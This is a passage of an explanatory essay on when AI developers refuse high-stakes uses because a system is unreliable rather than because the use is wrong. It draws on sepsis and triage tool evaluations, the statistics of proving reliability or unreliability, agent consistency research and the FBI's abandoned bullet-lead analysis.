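# Refusing High-Stakes Uses of AI Because the System Is Unreliable Rather Than Because the Use Is Wrong

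## What does it mean to refuse a use because the system is unreliable?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often restrict what customers may do with them, sometimes because they think a use is wrong and sometimes because they think the system is too unreliable for it. Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, gave one reason of each kind in February 2026, when it refused two uses that the US Department of War wanted it to allow. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values", and that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run weapons that choose and attack targets with no human decision in between.

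Amodei offered to work with the Department on making the systems reliable enough for weapons. He made no such offer about surveillance, and better accuracy would not have resolved his objection to it. The two reasons are easy to confuse, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch called both refusals "ethical red lines" in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

Reliability here means how often a system performs a specified task correctly in the conditions where people will use it. People justify a reliability-based limit by citing the system's error rate on the task, or the lack of any test of it. They justify a moral limit by arguing that the use is wrong however well the system performs it. The wording of a prohibition may not show which kind it is, so it usually helps to ask whether the objection would still hold if the system made no mistakes.

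Suppose an emergency department wants software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and the developer refuses to license its software for this job. The developer might say that the software misses too many patients with sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat look like those of lesser illnesses. Michigan researchers tested a real sepsis warning tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into the patient records of many US hospitals, against 38,455 hospitalisations. According to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%, even though it issued alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients.

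The developer might instead say that a person in danger is owed a decision by another person who can answer for it afterwards. On that view, even a tool that caught all 2,552 cases should not decide who waits. Either reason could lead the developer to write the same sentence in the licence, but a better model could resolve only the objection that the tool is unreliable.

Ordinary people hold both kinds of objection too. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites earlier research in which some opponents of autonomous weapons objected on principle to machines killing, while others' opposition depended on expected outcomes and effectiveness. The paper's own survey of 9,000 people in nine countries found that fully autonomous lethal force was, in every country, the least popular of six military uses of AI. But the survey measured only the objection of principle, so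 we can't determine from it how much of the unease would fade if the weapons worked well.

### Three claims about unreliability

Someone who calls an AI system unreliable may mean that tests have shown it failing at the task, that no test has shown it succeeding, or that nobody can run a test realistic enough to settle the matter. These claims need different evidence, and different people are responsible for finding it.

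Anyone who says that a system fails has to show it, which is hard partly because the measured failure rate depends on the format of the test. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave written patient cases to the consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to the emergency department. But the test made the tool pick one of four letters and barred it from asking questions, which is not how patients use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency cases, in their basic versions, to six other leading models. With the original prompt, the models rated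 17% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. When the models could answer in their own words, the figure rose to 50%, but the four-letter scale scored these answers as misses even though all of them told the patient to get care the same day.

This does not show that ChatGPT Health is reliable, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. But anyone who claims that a system failed has to defend the test as well as the result. A tool can also be useless in one hospital and helpful in another. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of the original Epic model produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Errors do not always injure patients, either. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, lists studies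 in which AI tools underrated the urgency of 2% to 17.2% of cases, but none of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. If evidence of failure holds up against these objections, the seller must show that the finding does not apply to the buyer's case or that a later version has fixed the fault.

For a few tasks, an argument can show that a system is unreliable even without a measurement of its errors. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, describe some tasks as conceptually impossible, such as reading "criminality" from a face. No plausible link connects the data to the trait, so improving the software would not help. Raji and colleagues caution that such arguments sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, which makes them harder to use in practice than a record of errors.

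Often, though, critics have no bad result to cite because nobody independent has tested the system. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025, according to the company, 731 hospitals were using it. Yet Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, knew of no earlier test of it by outsiders across several centres. During those years a critic could honestly have said that no such test had shown version 2 to work, but not that it had failed. That distinction proved important when Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same scale and outperformed the old version at every site, although most of its alarms were still false.

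Here the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the system in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that developers of consumer health tools should demonstrate safety in emergencies, through outside tests, before releasing them widely. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further. They examine software that predicts something about a person's future to make a decision about that person, such as on bail, hiring or a child welfare investigation. They would treat every such system as illegitimate by default until its developer explains how it avoids seven recurring flaws.

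Both proposals assume a developer who wants to deploy and a public that needs protection. When the developer refuses a use, the customer who wants it has to provide the evidence instead, possibly without the access to the model that good testing requires.

The remaining claim is that nobody can test the system realistically. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives two reasons to take this claim seriously for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for many different tasks. Representative tests are technically difficult to design, and some faults appear, or change form, only in real use. Hospitals can partly avoid this problem by running a model silently, so that it scores real patients while nobody acts on the scores. The four health systems did this with the old Epic model after switching to the new one. Some other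 settings don't allow such a trial. If an opponent will study a system and change tactics to defeat it, a realistic test would have to reproduce tactics that don't exist until the system is in use.

When a system can't be tested for reliability, nobody can meet the burden of proof, so whoever carries it loses. The refusal lasts indefinitely if the burden falls on the party that wants the use, and the use goes ahead by default if it falls on the objector. Anyone who calls a system untestable should therefore explain which condition no test can reproduce. Otherwise, a developer that simply hadn't bothered to test its system could claim that testing was impossible.

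### The forms a limit can take

The simplest form of refusal is to decline the sale. The developer then has nothing to police, but the buyer also loses every harmless use of the same system.

A contract term is a narrower kind of refusal, in which the developer sells the system but excludes a purpose. Anthropic's two refusals were exceptions of this kind to what the Department of War could do with Claude. Such a term depends on whether the developer can find out what the customer is doing and is willing to act if the customer ignores the term.

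A label stating the intended use requires less of everyone, but people can easily disregard it. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people in trouble use consumer health tools for triage even when the tools carry explicit disclaimers about diagnosis and treatment. Professional buyers miss labels too. Amazon maintained that police should set its face recognition service to report only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. Raji and colleagues recount that the default was lower, the advice was deep in the manuals, and at least one police customer said it had not known that the setting needed changing.

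A technical block withholds the output in the software itself, so it does not depend on anyone reading the manual. Such a block might enforce Epic's advice for version 2 of its sepsis model, which is to discard scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if no blood count is available yet. Epic recommends this because its own tests found those scores too variable. When Wong and colleagues applied the rule, it removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, so a hospital that followed it would need another way of catching those patients.

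Finally, a developer can withdraw a product already on the market. Epic stopped selling its original, one-size-fits-all sepsis model after a critical study in 2021 and a run of news reports, according to Wang and colleagues, but more than 100 health care organisations were still running it in August 2025, by the company's figures. A recall goes further because it covers units that customers already own. Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector in 2014 after discovering that its wave-to-silence feature could switch the alarm off by accident.

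### The case for reliability reasons, and the doubts

Unreliability is an attractive reason to refuse a use largely because an opponent can check it. A hospital that doubts a developer's claims about missed sepsis can count the missed cases in its own records. Raji and colleagues argue that such measurements ground a claim of harm in evidence that is hard to deny.

The parties also don't have to share moral views. A pacifist and a general may agree on little about weapons, but both have reason to reject one that hits the wrong people.

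In the United States, a complaint that an AI system does not work also needs no new statute, because regulators can already act against misleading claims about a product and buyers can sue when goods do not do what the seller promised. Existing law fits AI imperfectly, however. Raji and colleagues noted in 2022 that defective software had never led to a verdict under product liability law, which covers injuries from faulty goods.

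Reasons based on a system's unreliability may not last, because an error rate describes one version of the system and developers replace versions quickly. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three newer chatbots underrated the urgency of 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk breathing cases. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so these figures don't show whether chatbots have improved, but any argument for limiting the newer chatbots will have to use their own error rates.

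An objection about reliability may also hide another motive. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) advises American opponents of emotion-recognition and crime-prediction software to make its failure to work their central argument. This is sound tactics, but it leaves open whether proof that the software worked would change their minds. In Europe, critics of emotion recognition attacked both its weak science and its unjust effects. The EU's AI Act then banned it at work and in education but left room for its use in criminal investigations. That distinction is hard to explain by accuracy alone, since a method that lacks a scientific basis at work also lacks one in a criminal investigation.

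The last doubt is that someone has to decide how many errors are too many, and that looks like a moral choice. When Wong and colleagues set the new Epic model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Catching more cases would mean more false alarms, and statistics can't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, which Heather Douglas defines in *Inductive Risk and Values* as the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject this as an account of science in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They argue that researchers can set standards of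 evidence without appealing to social values, and that what to do with a finding is a separate question.

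## How can a developer show that a system is unreliable for a task?

A developer that refuses a use because the system is unreliable needs evidence that a disappointed customer can't easily dismiss. The method comes mostly from medicine and engineering. The developer specifies the task and its conditions, sets the error rate it would tolerate, draws a representative sample of cases, tests the system blind, reports false positives and false negatives with a margin of uncertainty, and names the conditions the test did not cover. The order matters because a tester who has already seen the results can choose a tolerance or a sample to suit them.

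### Setting up the test

Suppose a customs agency wants a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to choose which passengers to search for smuggled goods based on their booking records. "Screening passengers" is too vague to test, so the developer has to write down which records the model sees and in which languages, what instructions it gets, which version runs, and whether an officer reviews its choices before a search. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, points out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) own definition of reliability includes performing as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions".

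The officer's review can by itself change whether the system is judged reliable enough for the task. AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

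The developer then sets the tolerable error rate. That is partly a moral judgment, but whoever makes it should do so before the test, because testers have biases. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that such evaluations leave researchers a lot of freedom in design and interpretation, and that the team's well-known position on superintelligence could influence its work. The team recruited some collaborators who did not share its views. A developer that has already refused a customer has a stronger bias, so it would do well to agree on the error rate with the customer before testing.

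The cases should be a random sample of the passengers the model would screen. A collection of striking mistakes shows that the model makes mistakes, but not how often. Selected successes have the same limitation, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warned that its published examples of GPT-5 helping scientists were "not a systematic sample". The agency also has to search everyone in the sample, whatever the model recommends, or it will never learn about the smugglers the model missed. Because smugglers are rare, a random sample may contain none. In that case, the developer needs a separate set of known smuggling cases to measure how many the model catches.

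In a blind test, the cases are new to the model. A model's training data may include a public test, and an agent with internet access may look up the answers. In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary testing programme that keeps its data sealed off for this reason, although it is starting with only three tasks, all in image analysis. The people involved also need to be blind to the model's results, because officers who know which passengers it flagged may search those passengers more thoroughly.

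Finally, the developer reports false positives (innocent passengers flagged) separately from false negatives (smugglers missed), as researchers do when they test fingerprint and firearms examiners. It also lists what the sample left out. If every record came from one airport in winter, the results may not hold for another airport in summer.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the model makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For more than about 30 trials, that rate is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

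Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule because surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications. No patient in the series they examined died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. Yet the upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series, because some surgeons had reported so few operations.

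A developer needs about 3,000 trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300. A good system can fail the 3,000-trial test by bad luck, since even one with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of making at least one error.

Such trials can be expensive when experts have to supply the right answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite a test of contract reading whose 510 labelled documents cost an estimated $2 million. At that price, 3,000 cases would cost nearly $12 million. For very strict standards, testing alone is impractical. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion flight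 hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Aviation engineers therefore also analyse how each part could fail.

Showing that a system is unreliable usually takes much less testing than showing that it is reliable. If a developer tolerates an error rate of 1% and finds 9 errors in 200 trials, the measured rate is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true error rate. The whole interval lies above 1%, so the system has failed the test. If the true rate were 1%, nine or more errors would occur in only about one such test in 5,000.

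The same 200 trials could not have shown that the system met the standard, even if it had made no errors, because its true error rate could still plausibly have been as high as about 1.5% (3/200). That would have taken about 300 clean trials, since each one adds only a little evidence of reliability. Showing that a system is unreliable takes fewer trials, because a bad system produces errors quickly and even a few errors are very unlikely if the system meets a strict standard. For example, two errors in 50 trials are enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

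A developer may need only a few hundred cases to show that a system is unreliable, while a customer who wants the limit lifted may need thousands to show that it is reliable. This gives the developer an advantage in a dispute, but the advantage shrinks as the system gets closer to the standard. If the true error rate were 1.2% and the tolerance 1%, the developer would need roughly 10,000 trials for a 50% chance of showing that the system fails. The developer also has to fix the number of trials in advance, because a tester who continues until the results look bad enough will sometimes fail a system that meets the standard.

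Failing to show that a system is reliable does not show that it is unreliable. After 60 trials without an error, a developer can say that it has not ruled out an error rate of 5%, but not that the rate is 5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against treating an upper bound like this as a cautious estimate, because it can distort any later calculation that relies on it. The paper recommends combining the trial results with everything already known about the risk.

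How the interval is calculated also matters. The textbook formula takes the measured error rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When a system makes no errors, p is zero and so is the margin, as if the test had proved the system perfect. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of small tests and found that the formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow. With 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is more accurate in small samples, or a Bayesian one. For 9 errors in 200, Wilson's method gives an interval of 2.4% to 8.3%.

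### When real targets are rare

Even a system with a low error rate can be useless for screening if almost nobody is guilty. Suppose the customs agency screens 100,000 passengers, of whom 10 are smugglers, with a model that catches 95% of smugglers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 9.5 smugglers and about 1,000 innocent passengers, so only about 1% of the people it flags will be smugglers.

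A single accuracy figure is almost worthless here. This model is 99% accurate by the usual measure, but a program that flagged nobody would be 99.99% accurate and would never catch a smuggler. For half of the flagged passengers to be smugglers, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Showing that it had would take more than 31,000 trials on innocent passengers without a single false positive.

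Whether the 1% model is good enough depends on what happens to the people it flags. One in every 10,000 passengers is a smuggler, and the rate among flagged passengers is about 94 times higher. That might justify an extra X-ray of a suitcase, but it would not justify an arrest, since about 99 of every 100 people arrested would be innocent.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on where the model is used. On a route where one passenger in 100 is a smuggler, the same model would flag 950 smugglers and 990 innocent people out of 100,000, so almost half of its flags would be correct. The developer could refuse one customer and supply the other without contradicting itself, if it had stated how common it expected smugglers to be.

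### What is different about AI models?

The calculations so far apply to blood tests as well as language models. But AI models behave in ways that make the results from testing them in one situation harder to generalize to others.

AI systems perform unevenly, even across tasks that look alike to a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how the company's coding agents performed on work that its own researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Although both are technical jobs at the same company, testing the agents on one would have given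 a badly wrong idea of how well they did the other.

These figures do not come from a controlled test, since the researchers chose what to delegate. They also count a task as a success only if the agent finished it without human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the lower figure as agents failing 75% of such coding tasks, but agents may have finished some of those tasks after a person stepped in. This matters to a customer who plans to supervise the agent.

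Models can also give different answers to the same question. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on simulated customer service tasks (τ-bench) and general assistant tasks (GAIA), running each task five times. Where possible, they turned off the setting that deliberately adds randomness. The models still often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another.

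Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are by taking the share of runs p in which it succeeds at a task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a given task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents that are both right 60% of the time can therefore score very differently. One that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, and its owner can avoid using it for the tasks it fails. One that has a 60% chance of succeeding at every task scores 0.04, and it has only about an 8% chance of getting any particular task right five times in a row.

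Repeated runs measure consistency, but they don't replace new cases. A developer might run 300 passengers' records ten times each and report 3,000 clean trials. If the model behaves the same way every time it sees the same record, the test covers only 300 cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, not 0.1%. How much the repeats add depends on the task. In NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on the statistics of AI testing, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their results were fairly consistent across attempts at the same table problem but varied more across attempts at the same logic problem.

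Small changes in wording can also matter. Rabanser and colleagues had another model rewrite each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, and compared the success rates. The rates fell much more for some models than for others, although the newest models did modestly better. A developer that tests its model with one polished instruction may therefore learn little about how it will perform for customs officers who write their own. Surprisingly, most models performed well despite technical faults that the researchers introduced on purpose, such as failed database connections.

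Real conditions also drift away from test conditions. Rabanser and colleagues changed date formats and the names of data fields, and most models handled this well, but the researchers caution that an agent would meet other kinds of change in practice. They did not test deliberate attacks, which a deployed system may also face. For example, smugglers who learn that the model flags one-way tickets will start buying return tickets.

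The model itself also changes. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, although part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegated.

But a more capable version is not always more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability across two years of releases. They define overall reliability as the average of an agent's consistency, its robustness to changed conditions, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke rules less often, but they were hardly more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

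Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that a model that never makes a mistake is perfectly consistent, which a sceptic could cite as a reason to expect improving models to become reliable without separate effort. Their evidence is narrower than their argument. It covers two sets of tasks with one software set-up for each, relies on an AI model to judge rule-breaking, and includes no models newer than mid-2026. The study gives developers good reason to retest each version, since its results are a weak basis for predicting how the next one will do.

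### Why a benchmark average misleads in both directions

Developers usually report a system's performance as its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The overall score can make a system look better at a particular task than it is. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 50 resemble the customer's task. If a model correctly answers only 30 of those 50 but 940 of the other 950, it scores 97% overall while getting 40% of the relevant questions wrong.

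A score can also overstate performance if the model has seen the questions before or if they are easier than the real work. Even a fair score measures accuracy only on the questions asked. NIST distinguishes this from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a wider margin of uncertainty because a different sample of questions could have produced a different score. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed clearly on the benchmark itself, but not when NIST used the wider margin.

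An average can also make a system look worse than it is. An agent with success rates of 79% and 25% on two equally common tasks averages 52%, which would put off a customer who needs only the task it does well. Errors in the test itself can lower scores too. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. The models scored significantly higher on the remaining 26. A developer that used the full set to prove its own system unfit would have counted some correct answers as failures. The scoring format can also cause this, as with the health chatbots whose advice to get care the same day counted as a miss.

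Breaking the average score down by task helps, but it leaves few questions for each task. Bowyer and colleagues note that a well-known mathematics benchmark has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems. In the invented example, 20 failures in 50 questions give an interval of about 28% to 54% for the failure rate. That is enough to show that the model fails a 1% standard, but not to determine its failure rate precisely. For most high-stakes uses, the developer will have to build a test for the task itself.

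Averages also hide how severe errors are. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% would have an excellent average score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern in which most of an agent's failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and measure it separately, multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach.

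### What a statement of unfitness would contain

A developer that has done this work can publish a short statement that its system is unfit for one named task. With invented results, the statement for the customs agency might look like this:

| Part of the statement | Customs example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, date of the test, full instructions, and the records and tools available to the model |
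| Task | Choosing passengers to search from English-language booking records, with no officer reviewing the choice |
| Standard, fixed before the test | Flag no more than 1% of innocent passengers and find at least 90% of smugglers |
| Sample | 200 innocent passengers drawn at random, and 20 known smuggling cases, none of them public |
| Innocent passengers flagged | 9 of 200, or 4.5% (95% interval 2% to 8%), which fails the standard |
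| Smugglers found | 19 of 20, or 95% (95% interval 76% to 99%), which is too few cases to settle the matter |
| Repeated runs and rewording | 6 of the 9 wrongly flagged passengers escaped a flag on at least one of four repeat runs, and rewording the instructions changed the result for 5 others |
| Expected result in use | About 4,500 innocent people flagged among 100,000 passengers, for 9 or 10 smugglers found |
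| Not covered | Other languages, other airports, and smugglers who know how the model works |
| What would reopen the question | A new version that makes no errors on 300 new innocent passengers and 30 new smuggling cases |

Several of these entries follow what the Princeton researchers recommended to NIST, which was drafting guidance on benchmark tests. The researchers want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs and wordings, to give the worst outcomes as well as the average, and to say whether a claim applies to a system that assists a person or one that acts alone. They also want evaluators to release transcripts, the full records of what the system did, so that outsiders can check the scoring. In the customs example, publishing the transcripts would compromise passengers' privacy and make the cases useless for testing later models. The developer could instead publish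 a few disguised cases and let an independent laboratory hold the rest.

The developer also has to limit its statement to what the evidence supports. In the example, the developer can say that the model flags too many innocent passengers, but not that the model misses too many smugglers. The results also don't justify refusing a different job, such as translating customs forms. If the developer had run no tests, it could say only that the model was untested, and most of the table would be blank.

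Customers will probably pay most attention to the last entry, because it lists the evidence that would change the developer's mind. The amount of evidence required should follow from the standard, as it does here, where a 1% limit requires about 300 trials without a failure.

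## What did forensic science do when its methods failed testing?

For decades, US crime laboratories linked suspects to fingerprints, bullets, hairs and bite marks without running the kind of blind test that the customs developer would need. Some examiners told juries they were 100% certain, or that their error rate was zero. When outside scientists asked for the error rates, nobody knew them for most of these methods. Laboratories and officials then had to decide whether to give up each method, restrict it, or keep using it while researchers tested it.

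Doubts about older forensic methods began with DNA testing. Enthusiasts called DNA testing infallible in the late 1980s, when laboratories still had no validated procedure for deciding whether two DNA patterns matched. After a New York court excluded DNA evidence in a 1989 case, scientists developed reliable procedures, and investigators could then use DNA to check the older methods. By 2016, DNA tests on old evidence had exonerated 342 people, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). In many of those cases, experts had wrongly told the jury that a similar hair, bullet or bite mark implicated the defendant with high certainty.

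### Two tests of validity

Congress ordered a broad review in 2005, which led to the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). The Council, which conducts studies for the US National Academies, concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only method that researchers had rigorously tested and shown to consistently link evidence to a specific person or source. For many other methods, it found very few published studies of their validity. It did not call them worthless. An examiner with a microscope may be able to say something reliable about the kind of person a hair came from without being able to identify that person.

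PCAST, a panel of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama, turned this criticism into two tests. The first, foundational validity, requires studies showing that a method is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same answer again), reproducible (other examiners get that answer too) and accurate enough for its intended use. The studies must also have measured how accurate it is.

When a laboratory method follows a fixed procedure that leaves little to judgment, researchers can test each step separately. In fingerprint work, the decisive step is the examiner's own judgment, so researchers need a "black-box" study. They give many examiners many pairs of samples, knowing which pairs truly match, and count the wrong answers.

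For a method to be valid as applied in a particular case, the examiner must have shown in tests that they can use it, must have used it properly in that case, and must not claim more for the result than the studies support. If the method's false positive rate is 1 in 50, for example, the examiner should not imply that the rate is lower.

Evidence can pass one test and fail the other. Two people's DNA profiles almost never match by chance, but laboratory staff mix up or contaminate samples much more often than that, so a sound method can still produce a false match. A result from an unsound method means little, however carefully the examiner works.

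### What the error studies found

Fingerprint examiners had worked for more than a century without suitable studies of their error rate. After the 2009 review criticised them for this, the FBI laboratory took the lead in running some. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, but warned that its false positive rate was probably higher than many jurors expected. The best estimate from the FBI's study was 1 in 604, though the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 306. The best estimate from another crime laboratory's study was 1 in 24, and the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 18. Flaws in the studies may explain some of this 25-fold difference, but examiners have no single error rate that they can quote for every fingerprint.

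Firearms examiners look at the marks on a bullet or cartridge case to decide whether a particular gun fired it. The only well-designed study PCAST could find, by the government's Ames Laboratory, estimated a false positive rate of 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. This was better than the worse of the two fingerprint results, but PCAST still did not accept firearms comparison as foundationally valid. It objected to the amount of evidence rather than the error rate, because a single study, not yet published in a journal, could not show that other researchers would get the same result. PCAST could not rely on many of the earlier studies because they had underestimated false positives by a factor of at least 100.

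Bite-mark comparison did much worse. Examiners typically reported false matches more than 10% of the time, and sometimes far more often. Several of the studies were also too easy because they were "closed-set", meaning the true biter was always among the candidates and examiners could find the answer by elimination. Examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST thought the method was unlikely to become valid and advised against spending much on trying to develop it.

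PCAST found no suitable study of matching a shoeprint to one particular shoe. A critic in 2016 could therefore say that bite-mark comparison had failed its tests, but not that shoeprint matching had, because it had never been properly tested. Researchers have since run new tests of fingerprint and firearms examiners, so PCAST's figures for those methods are no longer the latest.

### The FBI gives up bullet-lead analysis

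In 2005 the FBI stopped comparing the lead in bullets, which is the closest parallel to a developer refusing a use of its own system. The FBI had been the only laboratory doing this work since the early 1980s, so it could end the practice alone.

Investigators compared bullet lead when they had no gun, or when a bullet was too mangled to show marks from the barrel. An FBI examiner measured traces of elements such as copper, arsenic and antimony in the crime-scene fragments and in the suspect's bullets. Manufacturers melt lead in large batches, and the FBI assumed that each batch had its own mix of elements. If the measurements agreed closely enough, the examiner testified that the bullets probably came from the same source.

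The FBI first tried the technique after the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963. *FBI's Forensic Test Full of Holes* (Solomon, 2007) reports that the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told the official inquiry that the results were not good enough to match any of the fragments. The FBI laboratory nevertheless used the technique in about 2,500 cases between the early 1980s and 2004, and prosecutors presented the results at trial in fewer than 20% of them, according to an FBI press release (2007).

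The FBI had reason to doubt the assumption about batches by 1991, when its own study found bullets of identical composition that the maker had packaged 15 months apart, and single boxes that held bullets of several compositions. But the examiners kept testifying. One told a Florida jury that in his opinion all the bullets in the case "came from the same box of ammunition".

The challenge that finally led to a review began with Jacqueline Behn, whose brother Michael was accused of murder in New Jersey, according to *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis* (Gallagher, 2005). Solomon reports that a woman trying to help her brother in such a case approached William Tobin, an FBI metallurgist, but the FBI did not let him assist while he worked there. After retiring in 1998, Tobin studied the method with Erik Randich, a metallurgist at a government laboratory. By 2001 they had found that the lead's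 composition changed within a batch during manufacture. Tobin also bought bullets in Alaska and found that shops in the same community often sold large numbers with the same composition and date, so many local people might own matching bullets.

The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that defence lawyers had begun hiring experts and that some had won acquittals. In 2002 the FBI asked the National Research Council to examine the chemistry, the statistics and the conclusions that examiners drew from a match.

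### What the reviewers found

The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) found the FBI's chemistry sound, judging its instruments the best available for the job and its choice of seven elements appropriate. It also recommended better quality control and proper tests of the examiners.

The statistics were weaker. The FBI's written procedure, called chaining, compared each bullet with the next and grouped those that looked alike. Suppose the ranges for one element are 0.8 to 1.2 in bullet A, 1.1 to 1.5 in bullet B and 1.4 to 1.8 in bullet C. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, so chaining can put all three in one group even though A and C don't overlap.

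By the time of the review, the FBI seemed to have replaced chaining with an unwritten rule. Examiners took each bullet's average measurement plus or minus two standard deviations (a measure of how much repeated measurements vary) and declared a match if the ranges overlapped for all seven elements. If the two bullets' measurements vary equally, their averages can differ by up to four standard deviations and still count as a match. The FBI claimed a false match rate of 1 in 2,500 for this rule. The reviewers recommended other statistical tests and better ways to estimate the false match rate.

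But the most serious problem would have remained even if that figure had been right. A rate of 1 in 2,500 describes how often the test confuses two different batches of lead, whereas a jury wants to know whether the bullet came from the defendant. One batch could yield anywhere from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets. FBI research had also found up to 14 different compositions in a single box of bullets. To interpret a match, an expert would have needed to know how many matching bullets were on sale near the crime, and manufacturers either had no such records or kept them secret.

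The National Research Council therefore ruled out any testimony that a bullet came from a particular box. It would have let an examiner say that a match made it more likely that two bullets came from the same batch, but only if the jury also heard how large a batch could be. It did not tell the FBI to stop using bullet-lead analysis, which it thought could still provide useful supporting evidence in some cases and would become more reliable with its reforms.

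### What the FBI admitted and what it denied

At first, the FBI defended bullet lead analysis, citing about 50 peer-reviewed articles in a February 2004 press release, *National Academy of Sciences Releases FBI-Commissioned Study on Bullet Lead Analysis*. It also suspended the tests that month but didn't disclose the suspension until late March 2005, according to *FBI bullet test misses target* (Post, 2005). By then a New Jersey appeal court had rejected the method and reversed a murder conviction.

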